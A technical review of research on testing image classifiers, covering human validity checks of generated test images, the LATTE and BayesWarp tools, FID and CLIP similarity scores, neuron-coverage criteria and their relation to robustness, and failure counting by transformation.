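On average, the validators agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. A program that approved every image would have averaged 88%, because people judged most of the images valid. Both validators approved all 25 of the MNIST and ImageNet images that people found invalid. DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's MNIST digits that people could read, because their backgrounds contain slight noise that doesn't occur in the training images.

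Even a perfect validity check would not show whether an image kept its label. If Sinvad turns a 5 into a typical house-number 1, a VAE trained on house numbers will reconstruct it well even though the label has changed. Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's SVHN images. Their verdicts matched people's on 90% of the undisputed ones, but only six images had kept their label.

### Later checks by people

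The five tools differed in both how they searched and how they generated images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, removed the difference in search by using one method with three kinds of generative model, and recruited 364 people to check the results. One kind was a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise.

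With the larger of two step sizes, the diffusion model produced 95 failures on SVHN. Both people saw a house number in 22 of them, and four had kept their label. For pizza photographs, it produced 73 failures, all of them valid, and 63 still showed pizza. Thus 4% of the SVHN failures and 86% of the pizza failures passed the human check, with the same search method and the same kind of generator.

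The diffusion seeds were themselves generated images. The researchers counted a seed as usable if the classifier gave it the label they had requested from the generator, so no person had confirmed the reference label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also starts from random noise. People rated its images as up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier tools, but a realistic image can still have the wrong label.

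Limits on closeness don't remove the need for a human check either. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) screened generated images by L2 distance and by structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The similarity limit was 0.95, where 1 means identical. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of its source class, so one question covered both validity and the label.

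Participants judged 25 images for each setting. They accepted 44% to 80% on MNIST, 52% to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 88% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST. Some rejections may be due to bad seeds, since one of the paper's examples starts from a generated digit that people had rejected. The L2 limit of 0.2 is hard to interpret. On raw pixel values from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 0.2 would reach the limit, so the researchers presumably rescaled the distance.

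### LATTE: moving towards another class

Two papers from June 2026 report thousands of failures and no human check. In the first, Duan and colleagues present LATTE, which generates images with a VAE whose latent vectors are built from a fixed set of learned codes. It works as follows:

1. Encode the seed, and encode an "anchor", a real image from another class.
2. Move three tenths of the way from the seed's latent vector to the anchor's: z = z_seed + 0.3 × (z_anchor − z_seed).
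3. Replace the result with the nearest learned codes and decode it into an image.

Tramèr and colleagues also moved their L∞ images towards another class, but LATTE does so in latent space and stops early to keep the image close to its seed. LATTE's developers found that images increasingly resembled the anchor once the tool moved them more than halfway towards it.

LATTE limits changes to a fraction of the distance to the anchor and sets no pixel threshold, so a more distant anchor allows a larger change. Decoding also alters the image, because a VAE's reconstructions aren't exact. A run with a step of zero would show how many label changes come from reconstruction alone, but the experiments start at one tenth.

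LATTE's main oracle looks for a change from the seed's label, and its second looks for disagreement between two networks.

### BayesWarp: changing the pixels that matter most

Duan and Yang, two of LATTE's three developers, also worked on the second tool, BayesWarp. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, describe a method that alters pixels directly, in four steps:

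1. Estimate how much each pixel influences the network's answer, keep the top 10%, and draw boxes around them that cover at most 60% of the image.
2. Lay a coarse grid over that region, with one number per cell for the amount of brightness to add.
3. Pick a target class. A statistical model predicts how well each of 32 candidate changes would work and how uncertain that prediction is, and the tool takes the candidate with the highest sum of the two.
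4. Record a failure whenever the network's label differs from its label for the seed. Continue towards the same class until its budget runs out, then try another class.

For MNIST, the grid has a single cell, so the tool brightens or darkens the whole region by the same amount, apart from some random noise.

The search scores each image by the network's confidence in the target class, t, and in the original class, o. The score is λt − (1 − λ)o, with an "adaptive" weight λ = t/(t + o). But the weight cancels out:

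(t² − o²)/(t + o) = t − o.

The tool simply tries to increase the target's lead over the original class.

BayesWarp doesn't limit an image's distance from its seed. It clips pixel values to between −0.1 and 1.1, slightly wider than the valid range of 0 to 1, and clips the grid numbers to a range that the paper doesn't specify. Pixel values outside 0 to 1 can't be saved in an ordinary image file.

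### The failure counts

Both teams used 100 correctly classified seeds per network and 10,000 generated images per seed. The table gives the counts for LATTE's single-network oracle and for the best-performing version of BayesWarp on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Network | LATTE | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 2,982 | 3,190 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 2,875 | 3,829 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 5,513 | 4,752 |
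| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 4,802 | 5,265 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 6,137 | 5,754 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 6,284 | 5,604 |

These counts are hard to convert into adversarial rates because it is unclear whether they are averages per seed or totals for all 100 seeds. Roughly 30% to 60% of the images failed if they are averages, and the rates are a hundred times lower if they are totals. LATTE's table lists the time needed for 10,000 images beside each count, which suggests that the counts are averages.

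Both papers also contain figures that need explaining. LATTE's main table gives 2,875 failures for LeNet-5, while a later passage gives more than 4,300 for the same network and step size. For BayesWarp, the researchers replaced the guided search with random sampling and counted again. In all six networks, the new count is 5% of the original to the last printed digit, as with LeNet-4 (159.5 against 3,190.4). Six separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely, so these figures are poor evidence that the guided search helps.

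BayesWarp's count also includes repeated failures of one kind, because the tool keeps searching in the same direction after it finds one.

In both papers, the developers treat a changed label as a sign that the network is too sensitive, not as a definite error. Even that weaker claim depends on what the image shows, because a network isn't too sensitive if it changes its answer when a 4 has become a 9.

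LATTE's two-network oracle avoids this problem because it doesn't use the seed's label. On SVHN, the two networks disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 generated images. Their accuracies are 96.2% and 95.6%, so they can disagree on at most about 8% of the ordinary test images. When they disagree on a generated image that clearly shows one digit, at least one of them is wrong. But an image that blends two digits may have no correct label, and LATTE is designed to generate images partway between two classes.

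### Fréchet Inception Distance compares sets

In place of human checks, both papers report similarity scores. One is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which LATTE's developers use to compare generative models and BayesWarp's use to assess the test images. A network trained on photographs, Inception-v3, converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (how the features vary together) of two sets of images:

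FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID compares the mean and spread of the seeds' features with those of the tests' features, without matching each test to its seed. Suppose two seeds have feature values of 0 and 10, and a tool changes the first to 10 and the second to 0. The mean and spread stay the same, so the FID is 0, although each test is 10 away from its seed. Likewise, a tool that turned every image of a 3 into a typical 8 and every image of an 8 into a typical 3 could have an FID near zero while changing every label.

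BayesWarp's images have FIDs of 53 to 90. Duan and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that usually keeps pixel changes within a small threshold ε, and report FIDs of 266 to 473 for its images. If they used the usual thresholds, AutoAttack's images were certain to be close to their seeds, yet they scored far worse. FID may be useful for checking whether a whole suite looks like the original data, but it can't replace ε as a limit on how far each image is from its seed.

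### What CLIP similarity can show for a pair

BayesWarp's other score does compare each test with its seed. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to convert the two images into lists of numbers a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. For BayesWarp, the reported similarity is 0.92 or 0.93 on every network. These are probably medians, because 28.7% of the failures score below 0.8. With that many low scores, the mean couldn't exceed 0.928 even if all the other tests were identical to their seeds.

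The developers calculated the similarities after the tests and didn't use them to reject any failures. If they had required a similarity of at least 0.8, BayesWarp would have lost 28.7% of its failures, and ADAPT, an older tool in the comparison, would have lost 67.6%.

A low score is a good reason to look at an image, but a high score is less informative because CLIP can miss differences that are obvious to people. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large photo collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in a second model, DINOv2. *un²CLIP* (2025) lists nine kinds of difference that CLIP often misses, including orientation, the number of objects, and text. The image pairs in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, yet they differ in details that change the correct answer to a question, and people reliably notice the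 difference.

The scores also need a baseline, such as the similarity between seeds of different classes, which the BayesWarp paper doesn't report. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports that similarities between images were generally high, about 0.70 to 0.90. If that also holds for BayesWarp's images, a score of 0.8 is unremarkable. The problem could be worse on MNIST, where a 3 and an 8 are both white strokes on black.

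LATTE's developers measured closeness with DINOv2, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The mean distance was 0.112 on MNIST, 0.103 on CIFAR-10 and 0.066 on ImageNet, lower than for the two tools they compared it with. This is somewhat better evidence than a CLIP score, since DINOv2 detected differences that CLIP missed. But it also lacks a baseline distance between classes, and an average can hide the tests in which one extra stroke turned a 3 into an 8. By Lemma 4, a distance that always agreed with people's labels would amount to a perfect classifier.

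Combining several metrics may help. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compared 13 image metrics with people's judgments of validity and found that pixel-based and feature-based metrics mostly provided different information.

### Checking a sample

People can inspect a sample of the failures instead of all of them. In *DiffGAN* (2024), experts judged a sample of the generated images, and the researchers multiplied the valid share by the total number of images to estimate how many were valid. They also resampled the verdicts 1,000 times to see how much that share might vary.

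The same method would work for label preservation in LATTE or BayesWarp. A random sample of 400 failures would estimate the share that kept their label to within about five percentage points if the failures were independent. Many failures share a seed, so the real margin would be wider. With two people checking each image, the sample would require 800 answers, compared with 2,160 in Riccio and Tonella's design.

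Software can also check the label directly, by looking for the original object. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compared an object detector with seven people on 699 generated images. The detector and the people agreed on 521 images (75%). The detector rejected 99 images in which people saw the object and passed 79 in which they didn't. These errors nearly cancelled, so the detector's count of images containing the object was only 20 too low. A tester could use such a detector to estimate how many failures are real, after checking on a sample that its errors balance, but not to decide whether a particular failure is real.

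## Studies of whether coverage tracks robustness

Sun and colleagues compared their ten MNIST networks by treating high coverage with few failures as a sign of robustness. This makes sense only if raising coverage uncovers failures that other tests would miss, so that a network with few failures on a high-coverage suite has few others.

High plain neuron coverage doesn't show that a test suite would reveal a network's lack of robustness. On LeNet-1, the MNIST test set alone reaches 100% when any activation above zero counts as coverage, and adding images never lowers the score. A tester could add a faintly noisy copy of every image and keep the perfect coverage. The suite would probably contain very few adversarial pairs, even if a deliberate attack could fool the network on nearly every image. Experiments are needed to determine whether stricter coverage criteria track robustness.

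### One hundred classifiers

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong and colleagues (2019) calculated 25 metrics for 100 image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The metrics included neuron coverage and several refinements of it, such as k-multisection coverage. This metric divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.

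They measured coverage on the ordinary test images and robustness in two ways, neither of which depends on a particular attack:

- The Lipschitz constant is the measure of output change that Sun and colleagues also estimated for an MNIST network. A lower value is better.
- The CLEVER score estimates how far an image has to move before its label can change, using gradients sampled near the image. A higher value is better. According to *RobOT*, it can take hours to calculate for one image.

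To compare the metrics, they used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Take every pair of models. Let C be the number of pairs in which the model with higher coverage also has the higher CLEVER score, and D the number in which it has the lower one. Ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Dong and colleagues show most of the coefficients only in a figure, but in the text they give those between neuron coverage and CLEVER, which range from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.16, the model with higher coverage has the better CLEVER score in 42% of pairs, and at −0.29 in 35.5%. Choosing the model with higher neuron coverage as the more robust of two would therefore be slightly less accurate than choosing at random.

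Model size could explain part of this, since Pei and colleagues' larger MNIST networks also had higher neuron coverage on the same test set. A comparison across models may therefore mix the effect of coverage with that of size, and it doesn't show whether a test suite with higher coverage would find more failures in a given model.

Retraining is a closer test because it compares a model with its own earlier version. Dong and colleagues retrained models, measured coverage and robustness again, and found that models whose coverage rose did not necessarily become more robust. The coverage metrics correlated with one another, so agreement among several of them is not independent evidence of robustness.

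### How much the search contributes

Suites generated for coverage do contain adversarial pairs, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the failures reported for high-coverage testing more likely came from "adversary-oriented search" than from coverage itself. A coverage criterion divides the network's possible behaviour into many small regions. The study found adversarial examples throughout these regions, but natural images were very sparse in them. A tool that alters images to change their labels will therefore find failures wherever it searches, whether or not it is trying to reach new regions.

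Even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible on/off patterns, of which 10,000 test images can reach at most 10,000.

Li and colleagues' paper is short and preliminary, but it includes a test without adversarial search. As Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) summarise it in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, the number of misclassified natural images in a test set did not correlate with the set's coverage.

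The CIFAR-10 results for sign-sign coverage fit this explanation, since a gradient search that began with an attack produced a suite with a far higher adversarial rate than DeepConcolic's.

DeepConcolic is harder for Li and colleagues to explain, because it doesn't try to change labels. Neither does DeepCT, which found failures where random changes had found none. But that result doesn't show that coverage was responsible, since the solver also moves an image in directions to which the network's neurons respond. A fair control would use the same solver to switch randomly picked neurons, without tracking which ones earlier tests had covered.

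Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar control on another task, detecting people in crowded scenes. They altered images and counted an altered image as a bug if the detector's performance dropped far enough. In some runs, the image also had to raise coverage to count. They then retrained the detector on the bugs. Its performance improved by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the type of robustness, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

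### Adding a reward for coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, approached the problem from the other side. They took two standard attacks and made them raise coverage as well. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the search for a change δ to an image x becomes

minimise a·L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ·Σₗ D(outₗ(x + δ), U).

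The first two terms come from the original attack. L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, a sets the weight of L, and ‖δ‖∞ is the L∞ size of the change. The new term measures how far the activations in each layer l are from a uniform distribution U, in which every neuron is equally active. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With a large λ, the search favors changes that activate idle neurons, which raises neuron coverage.

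The other attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a threshold, here 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in L∞. Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two networks that steer a car. By varying λ and the layer it applied to, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each.

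Attacks succeeded less often as the weight on coverage grew:

| Weight λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

Some of this drop is expected, because adding a second objective to an attack leaves less freedom to optimize the first. The table shows that forcing coverage up causes a drop, but not that suites with higher coverage always find less.

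The researchers calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and coverage cutoff. Of these, 23 were positive, 33 were negative and eight had no value. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more). The next table gives the coefficients for four of the networks under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Network | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff 0.2 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.75 |
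|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet10 (MNIST) | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Conv2DNet (MNIST) | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| ResNet56 (CIFAR-10) | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet121 (CIFAR-10) | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

Neuron coverage appears to have no stable relation to attack success in these results. For FCNet10, raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.2 changes the correlation from clearly negative to strongly positive on the same suites. On ResNet56, the correlation is moderately positive for both attacks at cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5. Averaged over the networks, the correlation is between −0.08 and 0.10 in seven of the eight columns of the full table. The paper's abstract says that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

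The extra term also raised coverage only slightly. With the cutoff at 0.2, average coverage started at 22.8% and rose by about a sixth of that value. It remains untested whether a much larger increase would help. For the CIFAR-10 networks, PGD thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 are also above half the smallest distance between classes, so some successful attacks could have changed the image's true label.

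Raising coverage can make the classes a network predicts across a test suite less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 correctly classified MNIST images, 30 of each digit, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network then classified 45% of the images as 8s. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making images look more like 8s to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

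### Coverage as a measure of variety

A defender of coverage can reply that it is meant to measure how much of a network's behaviour a suite exercises, not whether the suite finds failures. Sun and colleagues made this kind of argument with an experiment in which sign-sign coverage rose as they added more kinds of digit, although each new digit also made the suite larger.

Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Yan and colleagues avoided that flaw by keeping the test suites the same size. When they varied the number of classes in the suites, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with it, mainly when there were few classes. When they varied the share of adversarial examples, neither criterion tracked it. A newer criterion, Surprise Coverage, did track that share but correlated only weakly with the number of classes. It measures how far each test's neuron outputs are from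 those of the training images, divides the distances into ranges and counts the ranges that the suite reaches.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, designed a criterion that was meant to do both. They argue that a single neuron is the wrong unit, because the neurons in a layer vary together and even a neuron below the cutoff can influence the answer. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), uses the covariance between neurons, which is large and positive when two outputs rise and fall together. If layer l has mₗ neurons,

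NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where i and j run over all the neurons in the layer. When i = j, the covariance is simply the variance of one neuron. The score grows as a suite spreads the outputs more widely, and it needs no cutoff.

To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test suites that they thought could obviously be ranked by variety. For a network that classifies film reviews, they used 17,500 real test reviews, an equally large set made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews, and a shuffled set ten times as large. The table shows the coverage each suite added beyond the training data.

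| Suite | Neuron coverage added (cutoff 0.75) | NLC added |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 2.19% | 1,279.81 |
| 100 reviews shuffled, ten times as many tests | 2.55% | 132.99 |
| 100 reviews shuffled, same number of tests | 1.00% | 11.01 |

Neuron coverage scored the larger set of scrambled reviews higher than the real ones, while NLC scored the real reviews much higher. The study used the same design for image classifiers, but added noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value instead of shuffling. It left out sign-sign coverage, which was too slow for modern networks, so the results don't show how that criterion, the main one in the ten-network study, would have performed.

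Yuan and colleagues also report that using NLC to guide test generation exposed more errors, and more varied ones, than the older criteria did.

### The 2026 critique of NLC

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) challenged both the NLC formula and the experiments used to compare it with other criteria. Two of the five researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop Surprise Coverage, a competing criterion.

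They object to the formula because adding tests should never lower a coverage score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, its variance is 100. If two more tests give 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, and it never reaches 100.

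Kim and colleagues shuffled ordinary test sets 20 times to measure how much the order of inputs affects the NLC score. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap reached 10.42%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every case, so the score reflects little of the other layers, even though NLC was intended to measure coverage layer by layer.

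The dispute over the experiments matters more for adversarial pairs. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should score a suite of successful adversarial examples above the ordinary test set. They also made attack-style changes to 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers, and expected these images to score below the full set of 10,000 because they revealed no errors. Many older criteria scored the adversarial suites above the test set, but only NLC scored the harmlessly altered images below it.

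Kim and colleagues reject both expectations. They argue that a suite of only unusual cases may reveal many faults yet cover little of the network's normal behavior, just as a single test that reveals a bug in an ordinary program usually runs less code than a full suite. They also argue that harmless alterations can be useful by bringing images closer to the point where the network changes its answer.

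As a check, Kim and colleagues generated 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network's training set-up, each with an inserted fault. The ordinary test set exposed 44 and the altered set 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered set is better, but the check only requires that the altered set not be clearly worse. However, they appear to have altered the whole test set, not 1,000 images. If so, the result doesn't refute the claim that 10,000 ordinary images are a stronger suite than 1,000 altered ones.

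They had no objection to the design of the experiments on guiding test generation, which remain the better evidence for NLC.

### A circular way to validate coverage

Sun and colleagues were not alone in using adversarial examples as a proxy for bugs. According to Kim and colleagues, most studies of coverage have judged criteria in the same way. The reasoning easily becomes circular:

1. A researcher decides to count adversarial examples as the faults.
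2. The researcher adds adversarial examples to a test set. Coverage rises, so the criterion appears to be sensitive to faults.
3. A tool then generates images that raise coverage. Some of them are adversarial, so the criterion appears to find faults.

Both results could arise if the criterion merely responded to the unusual activations that altered images produce. Yuan and colleagues' findings suggest that this happens. The older criteria gave a set of altered images a higher score than a set of ordinary images ten times as large, even though none of the alterations had changed the classifier's answer. None of the three steps compares coverage with faults found in another way, such as errors on natural images.

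The circularity matters less when the claim concerns only robustness to small changes, because in that case adversarial examples are what the researcher wants to find. Even then, robustness needs to be measured independently of the coverage search. Dong and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant and CLEVER, and a strong attack on the same seeds would also work. Kim and colleagues recommend real or deliberately inserted faults. They also suggest building a series of test suites, each containing the previous one, so that their order from weaker to stronger is clear.

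Few studies separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the search. In Guo and colleagues' survey, 36 papers evaluate a test generator by the number or share of failures it produces, while eight examine the effect of the coverage guidance. Guo and colleagues also list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing from 2019 to 2025. They call the evidence on coverage and model quality generally discouraging and find no agreed method for evaluating a coverage criterion.

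The exceptions mostly concern Surprise Coverage. In one study in the survey, a version of it prioritized error-revealing natural images better than both neuron-based criteria and measures of the network's uncertainty. A 2025 study found that some criteria correlated with failures under a metamorphic oracle, but the correlations varied with the dataset, suite size and transformation. Researchers are still extending these criteria to new kinds of model, as in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

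### RobOT: choosing tests by loss

RobOT selects tests by how much they should help in retraining the network, rather than by coverage. Youcheng Sun helped develop both RobOT and DeepConcolic.

Its measure uses the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a test x made from a seed x₀, with a threshold of ε in L∞, the first-order loss (FOL) is

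FOL(x) = ε‖∇‖₁ − (x − x₀)·∇,

where ∇ is the gradient of the loss at x and ‖∇‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. FOL estimates how much further the loss could rise if the test moved elsewhere within the threshold. For example, let ε be 0.1 and the gradient of a two-pixel image be (3, −1). At the seed, FOL is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the test raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, and the gradient stays the same, FOL is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The search has gone as far as it can.

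For L2, the researchers use ε‖∇‖₂, which leaves out the term for the distance already moved. A test at the edge of the permitted region can therefore have a large FOL even when no allowed move would raise its loss.

A low FOL usually indicates a strong adversarial example. RobOT can select equal numbers of tests from the two ends of the FOL ranking, so that the network retrains on both strong and weak adversarial examples. Across four collections of tests, FOL-based selection improved robustness by 30% to 85% more than DeepGini, which prefers tests on which the network is least certain.

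They also used FOL to generate tests and compared the results with those of ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool. They ran both tools for the same time on the same networks, then retrained the networks. The table shows the results after 20 minutes.

| Dataset | Tests: RobOT | Tests: ADAPT | Robustness improvement: RobOT | Robustness improvement: ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
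| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT found more adversarial examples than RobOT on every dataset, but they were less useful for retraining. Averaged over runs of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, the robustness improvement was 39.67% for RobOT and 24.79% for ADAPT. More than half of the total gap comes from Fashion-MNIST, and RobOT's advantage on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is only five to seven points. ADAPT's coverage-guided tests still made the networks more robust, but less efficiently than RobOT's.

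The robustness measure also favoured RobOT. The researchers defined robustness as accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images, half from Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack and half from PGD. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which FOL also measures.

The researchers also retrained networks on images from the two attacks and then tested them on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. The networks were on average 19% to 26% less robust to these images than to the attacks themselves. On CIFAR-10, they correctly classified only 14% to 19% of the tools' images. The researchers concluded that attack images alone are not enough for retraining and that the tests need more variety, measured in a way that does correlate with robustness.

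## A 2024 study of counting failures by kind

In the RobOT experiments, ADAPT found more adversarial examples than RobOT, but they were less useful for retraining. In *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024), Yuan, Wang and Su argue more broadly against counting failing inputs, because a high count can come from a search that keeps finding the same problem. They propose counting the kinds of change that make a network fail. Yuan and Wang had earlier helped develop the coverage criterion NLC, one of the search methods in this study.

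### Why one region can hold so many failures

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels. Where a boundary between regions is in the wrong place, the classifier mislabels some region of images. Each image is a single point in this space, so even a tiny mislabeled region contains an enormous number of images.

The number is finite for digital images, but one-step changes to many pixels combine in so many ways that it is still far too large to test exhaustively. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method for finding such regions in real networks. The method starts from one adversarial example and builds a region around it that provably contains only adversarial points, often more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

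A search that reaches such a region can raise its failure count for as long as it runs. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because every new image differs slightly from the last. The boundary is also curved, so a network can have several separate misclassified regions, and a search can keep finding failures in one without reaching the others.

### Two suites compared in three ways

Suppose two testers each generate 1,000 images from the same 100 seeds, for the same network. Suite A contains 900 adversarial pairs, each made up of a seed and a test, and all 900 tests lie in one misclassified region. Suite B contains 90 adversarial pairs, with ten tests in each of nine regions. In both suites, the failures come from 30 seeds. Suite A's single region can be close to that many seeds if it is a long strip running along the boundary.

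| Measure | Suite A | Suite B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pairs | 900 | 90 | How often do this generator's tests fail? |
| Seeds with at least one failure | 30 | 30 | For how many known images did the tester find a harmful change? |
| Misclassified regions | 1 | 9 | How many separate problems did the tester find? |

The adversarial rates are 90% and 9% for the same network, so the difference comes entirely from the generators. The number of affected seeds is closer to robust accuracy, because one failure shows that the network isn't robust at that seed. The number of regions is most useful to a developer who wants to know what needs repair. If both testers ran their tools for twice as long without reaching new seeds or regions, suite A could have 1,800 failures and suite B 180, while the other two rows stayed the same.

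More regions don't necessarily mean a less robust network, since one region that passes close to every seed is worse than nine that each affect a single seed. Regions are also hard to count, because two failures with the same wrong label may lie in one region or in two, and testers can't check by looking at a 784-dimensional space. Yuan and colleagues instead use something testers can observe, the type of change that produced the failure.

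### A list of 1,988 transformations

Earlier testing tools usually had fewer than ten transformations. Yuan and colleagues collected 44 from previous work: nine basic ones such as rotation and blurring, four kinds of weather and 31 artistic styles. They used an image generator to add 1,944 more for each of four datasets.

The generator G turns a latent vector z into an image. For a small step v,

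G(z + v) ≈ G(z) + J(z)v,

where the matrix J(z) records how fast each pixel changes with each number in z. The researchers split this matrix into independent directions, each of which changes one visible property, such as the way a face is turned. For local changes, they grouped neighbouring pixels that respond alike, which picks out areas such as a mouth. They then removed the part of each step that would alter the rest of the picture. They also discarded any direction too similar to another (a cosine similarity above 0.5) and kept only transformations that could change the network's answer.

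Five of the eight networks classify photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and share one list of 1,988 transformations. The other three work on human faces, animal faces and cars, and each has its own list. Together, the four lists contain about 8,000 transformations.

To validate the generated transformations, the researchers asked 18 doctoral students whether two changes were of the same kind, with three students answering each question. By majority vote, the students recognised the same transformation in 94% of cases and told different ones apart in 95%. This supports treating each transformation as one kind of change, but the researchers didn't ask whether the altered images kept their labels. They also set no distance threshold, so the failures they counted include much larger changes than those in adversarial pairs.

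### More transformations, no more failures

In the first experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave each network 5,000 tests and varied the number of available transformations from ten to 1,000. They compared nine methods. Five use coverage, surprise or the network's uncertainty to guide the search. Two rank images that a tool has already generated, and two are random baselines.

For all eight networks and all nine methods, the number of failures did not rise with the number of transformations. The correlation was between −0.24 and 0.14 for the ranking methods and their random baseline. For the guided methods and their random baseline, it was always negative, reaching −0.98. A tester with ten transformations would therefore have seen about as many failures as one with 1,000, and sometimes more, and could not have told from the count that 990 transformations were missing.

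A flat line is expected when the number of tests is fixed. If 40% of attempts fail on average, 5,000 tests give 2,000 failures whether they use ten transformations or 1,000. The decline under guidance needs another explanation. When an altered image doesn't fail but looks promising, a guided tool keeps it and alters it again. With few transformations, the tool soon repeats the same one and pushes the image further in the same direction. With hundreds, the next change is usually of a different kind, and darkening an image does little to help a later rotation cause a failure.

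### Counting each transformation once

The second experiment made all 1,988 transformations available and counted those that caused at least one failure. New failure-causing transformations appeared more and more slowly, and even after 10,000 tests the searches had not found them all. The search ran out of seeds after 4,000 to 6,000 tests when guided by NLC or uncertainty, the two guides that had generally produced the most failures. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search becomes trapped in regions it has already found.

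They then changed one rule, so that the tool never reuses a transformation that has already caused a failure. They call the property it changes, such as brightness, an "erroneous property" and count it once, however many images fail:

erroneous properties = |{t ∈ T : f(t(x)) ≠ f(x) for some image x}|,

where T is the list of transformations and f(x) is the network's label for x. Under the new rule, the number of erroneous properties rose steadily. In most cases, the search found all 1,988 in fewer than twice that many tests.

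Much of this improvement could occur even if guided searches never got stuck, because the original procedure picks transformations at random. Suppose every attempt has an even chance of causing a failure. After 10,000 random picks, each transformation has had about five attempts on average, and about 160 transformations still have no failure. New failing transformations appear more and more slowly because most picks repeat a transformation that has already failed. If the tool skips transformations that have already failed, it finds a new one every two tests on average and finishes in about 3,976 tests. Repeated picks alone can therefore produce both of the reported patterns. Adding a random search that never builds on earlier changes to the comparison would show how much of the slowdown comes from guided searches getting stuck.

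### Retraining on the failures

Yuan and colleagues also retrained each network on the failures from these searches, and the average loss over all the failures fell for every network. But when they calculated the loss separately for each transformation, it had risen for about 30% of them, so they state that all eight networks became more fragile to that share of the transformations.

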